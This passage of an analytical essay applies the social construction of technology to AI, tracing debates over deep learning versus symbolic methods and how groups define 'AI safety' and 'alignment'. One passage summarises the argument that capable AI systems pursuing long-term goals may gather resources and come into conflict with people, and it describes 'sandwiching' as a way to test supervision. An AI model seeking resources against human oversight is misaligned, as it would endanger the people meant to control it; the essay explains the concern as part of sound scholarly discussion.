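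This evidence is early, and the project plans to repeat its trials with better models. It would be rash to rely on the results after what happened with ARC-AGI-3. They suggest that a problem remains unsolved, but a case for premature closure also needs evidence of a better alternative, and nobody has shown that another kind of AI writes better research papers. Kapoor and his colleagues do not call for a different kind, and they expect present systems to keep improving quickly.

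### What became of the alternatives

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a purely symbolic system that Case and Danger tested on the ARC puzzles in 2026. The program has no neural network and looks for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the version before the games, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard.

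That is impressive for two people, and a fair comparison has to allow for how little effort has gone into such systems lately. But it is still far behind the 2026 contest, in which Faisal also reports that four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner reached 91.25 per cent. Case and Danger themselves favour neurosymbolic systems, which combine symbolic methods with neural networks, over a return to purely symbolic AI.

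The leading models may already be moving that way. Zeng and colleagues had existing language models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. They reported a score of about 99 per cent on the public games without changing the models. ARC Prize then observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and using its own shorthand to keep track of them. Researchers use the term "world model" for such an internal picture of how a situation works.

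Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A defender of deep learning could just as well reply that a network has learned to use symbols, so nobody needs to build them in. Marcus concedes that outsiders know little about how the system works, which makes it hard to say who is right. In SCOT's terms, the finding still has interpretive flexibility. It also complicates the charge of premature closure, because deep learning may be incorporating symbolic methods rather than excluding them.

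### A settled method with unsettled uses

By contrast, the two studies that explicitly apply SCOT to AI both found disagreement. Eynon and Young (2020), in *Methodology, legend, and rhetoric*, interviewed 34 people in universities, business and policy about AI for lifelong learning. They found a separate technological frame in each group and argued that commercial practices had the most power. Their interviews predate the spread of chatbots and concern only education.

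López del Castillo (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial generativa*, used existing literature rather than interviews to work out what generative AI means to five groups. Big developers see a service that can extend their dominance, and venture capitalists see a quick return. Employers want to cut labour costs, while many workers see a threat to their jobs. Governments worry about ethics and about paying for unemployment. López del Castillo concludes that generative AI is still in the phase of interpretive flexibility.

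That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Much of it comes from forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023, and it supports the claim that the groups have different interests better than the claim that they understand the technology differently. The five groups also exclude ordinary users, who were central to the bicycle case.

These findings are compatible with closure over deep learning because they concern a different question. Koch and Peterson studied which method the people who build AI use, while Eynon and Young, and López del Castillo, looked mainly at what AI is for and who gains from it. An employer and a trade union can fight over a chatbot even if neither cares whether it is a neural network. Similarly, cyclists could agree on the air tyre and still disagree about whether a bicycle was for racing or for getting to work.

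A dispute over uses can still reopen the choice of method if some group needs something the settled method cannot supply. A regulator that required a full explanation of every automated decision would give developers a reason to reconsider more transparent systems. Without such pressure, reopening the choice depends on those who can pay for the research. If Eynon and Young are right about where power lies, those are mostly companies for which deep learning already works well enough.

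## How groups and institutions define AI safety and alignment

The meaning of a word can close much as the design of a machine does. Adri de la Bruhèze showed this for "radioactive waste" in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), which uses the terms "closure" and "stabilization". He studied the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear technology after the Second World War. He asked why waste seemed to become a public problem suddenly in the early 1970s, after the country had been producing it for twenty-five years.

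### How the AEC settled what waste was

In the early 1950s the AEC's divisions disagreed about what they were storing. Military officials saw a raw material for radiological weapons. The engineers who made plutonium saw chemical waste, and the Division of Biology and Medicine saw a health risk. The Sanitary Engineering Branch, which for years consisted of two men, Arthur Gorman and Joseph Lieberman, saw a danger to the public and the environment and did not accept underground tanks as a permanent solution.

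Gorman and Lieberman looked for outside allies, and at their request the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee of geologists under Harry Hess of Princeton. In 1957 the Hess Committee recommended burying waste in salt formations, isolating it for at least 600 years, and building new plants only where the geology suited disposal. The AEC adopted burial as a plan for future commercial waste but rejected the recommendation about sites, because it wanted reactors close to their customers. By the congressional hearings of 1959, nearly everyone at the AEC could agree that existing practices were safe and that engineers would find a permanent solution, which did not yet exist, before commercial reactors produced much waste.

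The geologists kept objecting. In 1960 Hess wrote to the AEC's chairman to criticise how its laboratories put waste into the ground. The commissioners then asked the National Academy to rename his group, and in June 1961 the Committee on Waste Disposal became the Committee on Geological Aspects of Radioactive Waste Disposal. The commissioner who made the request said he wanted to end confusion with another committee. De la Bruhèze thinks the aim was to silence the geologists. In its reply to Hess, the AEC told him that his committee had no business evaluating current practices, which supports de la Bruhèze's view.

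The agreement lasted about ten years. AEC staff had come to regard their definition as a natural fact that needed no defense, so they were unprepared when people they had excluded redefined waste as a public problem. The closure has most of the features of a premature one, because the AEC used its authority rather than results to stop the criticism, and permanent disposal remained unsolved.

### One community's meaning of safety

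Vassilis Galanos, a researcher at the Edinburgh College of Art, applied SCOT to AI in a talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Galanos places the relevant social groups on a spectrum from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians", and sees a tentative closure by redefinition in Geoffrey Hinton's career. Neural network researchers once avoided the label "AI" because they feared unrealistic expectations. Hinton later embraced the label and became a prominent commentator on existential risk, while European lawmakers were writing their AI Act around perceived risks.

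Galanos also points out that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios between 2014 and 2018 with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This helps explain how the idea spread, but their lack of expertise is not evidence that the idea is wrong, and the same criticism does not apply to Hinton.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how such ideas spread, using the concept of an "epistemic community" rather than SCOT. An epistemic community is a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The AI safety community draws on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and her colleagues found that the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI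 progress, research, and prize competitions. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The study reports that most of them want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".

One of the prizes came from the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund published probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or forfeit most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that persuaded it to lower this figure to 7 per cent or raise it to 35, and encouraged entrants to post on the community's forums. Entrants could therefore win by showing that the fund worried too much about this risk, but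 not by arguing that another problem, such as discrimination in hiring, was more urgent.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats this study's warning about "epistemic monoculture", a metaphor Koch and Peterson also apply to deep learning. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check the claims of a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

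### The case for a separate field

There are good reasons to have a field devoted to catastrophes. Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but they could not learn from one that ended civilization. The danger also has no real counterpart in ordinary engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarizes the usual argument that more capable systems will pursue long-term goals with less supervision, and that almost any such goal gives a system a reason to gather resources, which may bring it into conflict with people.

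Research on this danger needs methods that a field studying only today's harms would have had little reason to invent. For example, people may have to supervise a system that knows more than they do, and researchers can test ways of doing this by "sandwiching". They choose a task where the model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert judges the result.

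Harding and Kirk-Giannini nevertheless reject the narrow definition. In their view, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. One reason is that the narrow definition separates problems with a common cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. Their other, practical reason is that a field should do better if it ranks projects by how much harm they prevent than if it rules some out in advance. Work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not.

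The practical argument assumes that a field can rank projects fairly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. In open competition, research on future systems would therefore tend to lose even where it mattered more, which is what defenders of a separate field fear.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that many researchers endorse the broad definition but act on the narrow one. Their evidence is mostly definitions, mission statements and forum posts, which only show what people say. Finding out which definition researchers act on would require examining which grants, papers and job applicants they accept.

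### Has "safety" become broader?

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in two directions. This would be evidence that no one community has closed the word's meaning, because closure should make other uses die out. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept crept horizontally when people applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague, and vertically when they applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight.

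Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind industrial safety standards, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They class adding systemic injustice and existential risk to this definition as horizontal creep, and adding harm to emotional wellbeing, such as dependence on a chatbot, as vertical creep.

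Much of this result depends on the starting point. Existential risk appears here as a late addition, although Ahmed and her colleagues found it at the centre of a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and anyone who starts from that meaning will see bias as the later addition. Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since safety engineers have always counted deaths as harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy, which is a fair point but applies to only part of existential risk.

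Fearnley and Habli's evidence establishes that governments, companies and researchers use the word in several ways at once. In SCOT's terms this is interpretive flexibility, although the paper does not use that phrase. Fearnley and Habli also report that these different uses have divided the field, with some researchers distancing themselves from work on existential risk because they do not want to be associated with effective altruism.

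### What 281 papers mean by "alignment"

Researchers who work on language, at least, have not settled on a meaning for "alignment" either. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews research on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. The review started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Keyword searches, automatic sorting by topic and three human readers reduced these to 281 papers. A program then grouped the papers by the vocabulary of their abstracts, which produced the following counts.

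| What "alignment" means in practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Producing the answers that people rate more highly | 75 |
| Matching human values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Refusing harmful requests, even under attack | 32 |
| Fitting a particular user | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

The most common meaning accounts for only about 27 per cent of the papers. Some of this variation is vagueness rather than interpretive flexibility. The human readers most often labelled a paper's aim "underspecified". Many alignment researchers have not said what they mean clearly enough for anyone to disagree with them, whereas the women and the racers who looked at the Ordinary bicycle had definite ideas that conflicted.

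A definition could still be stabilizing through the datasets researchers share. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers in the largest group use ratings as a stand-in for values, and that the availability of such ratings shapes their work. Safety researchers also often adopt the standards in existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit the system's future users. If enough researchers reuse the same datasets, they will come to take the judgments in them for granted, although nobody has argued for those judgments. Benchmarks redefined AI's problems in much the same way. The counts do not measure how far this has gone.

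They also come from one research community and leave out alignment work without a social focus, so they are weak evidence about the people Ahmed and her colleagues studied, many of whom publish elsewhere.

### Cooperation without agreement

Groups can work together without a common definition. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that several communities share loosely but each understands in its own way. It compares two American documents whose standards differ enough that a model could meet either one and fail the other. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as low risk in normal use, and counted discrimination among the risks. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, addressed models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

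President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons. In SCOT's terms, the groups behind it had postponed closure and proceeded with the work. Postponed closure describes AI safety in those years better than either closure or open conflict does.

Such an arrangement works until somebody has to apply the word, because an inspector who must pass or fail a model needs one meaning, and so does an official who must decide what to fund first. Such agreements are also easy to undo. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

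### When an institute changes its name

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that was broad on paper. Fearnley and Habli quote an official document that includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

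Officials presented this as both a change and a continuation. A press release from Kyle's department called it a "reset" (DSIT, 2025), while Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The word "always" does not fit the earlier document, but it may still be true of the work, because an institute can list bias in its scope and spend nearly all its time on weapons and hacking. Official documents cannot settle this, so a researcher would need to know how many people worked on bias before and after February 2025, and what they tested.

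Even so, the institute's work changed along with its name. It gained a team on criminal misuse, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, and its remit formally stopped covering bias. In his full statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle assigns bias to other parts of his department and mentions a "fairness innovation challenge". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had wanted a broad definition of AI safety, warned that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

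As the AEC did with the Hess Committee, British officials used a name to mark which questions a group of experts should leave alone. But Hess had been criticising the AEC, and there is no sign that the British government was trying to silence its own institute. Bijker described how people rewrite a history once they regard the matter as settled, and Kyle's "always" is a small example of this.

The US government also dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The official name had lasted less than two years in both countries. Written government definitions are not stable, and later officials could reverse these changes as easily as their predecessors made them.

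### How an argument cools

Legislators can also stop arguing about a problem without agreeing on how to define it. *Cooling down AI regulation controversies* (Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues, 2025) follows 51 sessions on AI in Chile's Congress in 2023 and 2024 and describes three "closure processes", the paper's own term.

Participants often treated AI as a neutral, finished tool, which took responsibility away from the people who design and deploy it. Legislators tied AI policy to immediate political concerns such as public safety, and neglected AI's environmental effects and the country's dependence on foreign technology. Some speakers, mainly from industry, offered ethical principles as a substitute for regulation. Offering principles this way resembles rhetorical closure, because a promise to behave well can make a problem seem solved, much as the Facile's makers promised "almost absolute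 safety".

A simpler explanation for the calm is that people who would have objected may not have taken part, so nobody had to persuade them. Humeres and her colleagues also report that participants held fairly similar views, that many of the technical experts had ties to companies, and that experts from outside computer science carried less weight. The study offers some support for this explanation, since they observed constructive exchanges under more favourable conditions and recommend a wider mix of disciplines. The matter had not closed in law either, since the bill was still before Congress in June 2026, according to Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*.

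### What a settled definition is worth

Engineers benefit greatly from agreeing on what "safe" means. International standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, build on the definition from safety science, and a company can often use compliance as evidence that it has met its legal duties. There is little such agreement in AI. Dönmez and Falenska conclude that alignment researchers lack a shared basis for comparing their results. Fearnley and Habli cite a related danger, "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

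A very broad definition of safety is also hard to act on. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

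Albergotti's comparison is a good one, but the American workplace safety agency can ignore discrimination because another agency deals with it. A narrow definition does a neglected group serious harm mainly when no other institution takes up its problem. The AEC's definition did so much damage because the AEC had sole charge of nuclear waste, so the geologists had nobody else to convince. Likewise, whether the narrower focus of Britain's institute matters to people harmed by biased systems depends on what the rest of Kyle's department does about bias.

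A definition of safety can also be settled for one system at a time. Britain's nuclear industry began using "safety cases" more than sixty years ago. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli hope that AI developers will use safety cases to state which harms they considered, how they reduced those harms and for whom. Regulators would then have something definite to enforce while the field continued to debate what safety means in general. A safety case would protect a group that the developer forgot only if people outside the company could read and challenge it.
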